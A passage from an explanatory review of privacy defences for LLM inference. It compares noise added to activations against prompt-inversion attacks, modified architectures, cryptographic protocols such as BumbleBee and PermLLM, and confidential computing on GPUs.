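The theorem shows that no Gaussian noise can be safe for every possible pair of activations while doing little damage. Bell acknowledges that real prompts may not differ much in the direction with the least noise, so the theorem doesn't by itself explain why all 1,536 covariances failed.

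Strong noise can still protect a prompt if the user accepts poor predictions. One kind sets the noise in each coordinate according to how sensitive the predictions are to that coordinate. It kept the attacker's success at or below 0.1% in all 32 combinations of model and layer that Bell tried. In another test on GPT-2, the same kind of noise stopped an inverter that had recovered 94% of prompts exactly from the full sequence of clean activations.

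Bell's main tests used only a single activation from one layer, while split inference usually leaks one for every token. The attacker could also compare candidate prompts' activations with the noisy one, which requires the weights or query access. For the largest models, Bell estimated the sensitive directions from only 200 examples, and different halves of the sample gave different directions.

Changing the model's architecture may work better than changing the noise. Bell trained small models whose predictions depend on only a low-dimensional part of each activation, which leaves more room for noise elsewhere. These models reached the middle ground that none of the 1,536 noise covariances had reached. However, they predicted text less well than ordinary models trained on the same number of tokens.

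### Encryption and secure hardware

Cryptography can protect a prompt even from an attacker who knows the model's weights, but Thomas and colleagues describe cryptographic methods as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. Lin and colleagues cite BumbleBee, a system that takes about 8 minutes to generate one token with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, so a 100-token reply would take more than 13 hours. PermLLM is faster because it uses shuffling for the slowest steps. It takes about 3 seconds per token with a 6-billion-parameter model over a fast connection, or about 5 minutes for 100 tokens.

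Confidential computing, which runs the model in a protected part of the processor that the server's owner can't read, is much closer to ordinary speed. According to Lin and colleagues, PipeLLM does this on GPUs with less than a 20% loss in throughput, for models with 13 to 175 billion parameters. Many existing data centres have older chips without this protection, and replacing them would be costly. Systems that combine a protected CPU with ordinary GPUs have to keep moving data between the two, which makes them incompatible with some techniques that providers use to speed up inference.

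Users of confidential computing still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the provider's configuration. Dong and colleagues recommend confidential computing as a step providers can take immediately, and advise protecting the whole model instead of individual layers. The key-value cache needs the same protection and shouldn't leave the enclave in plaintext.
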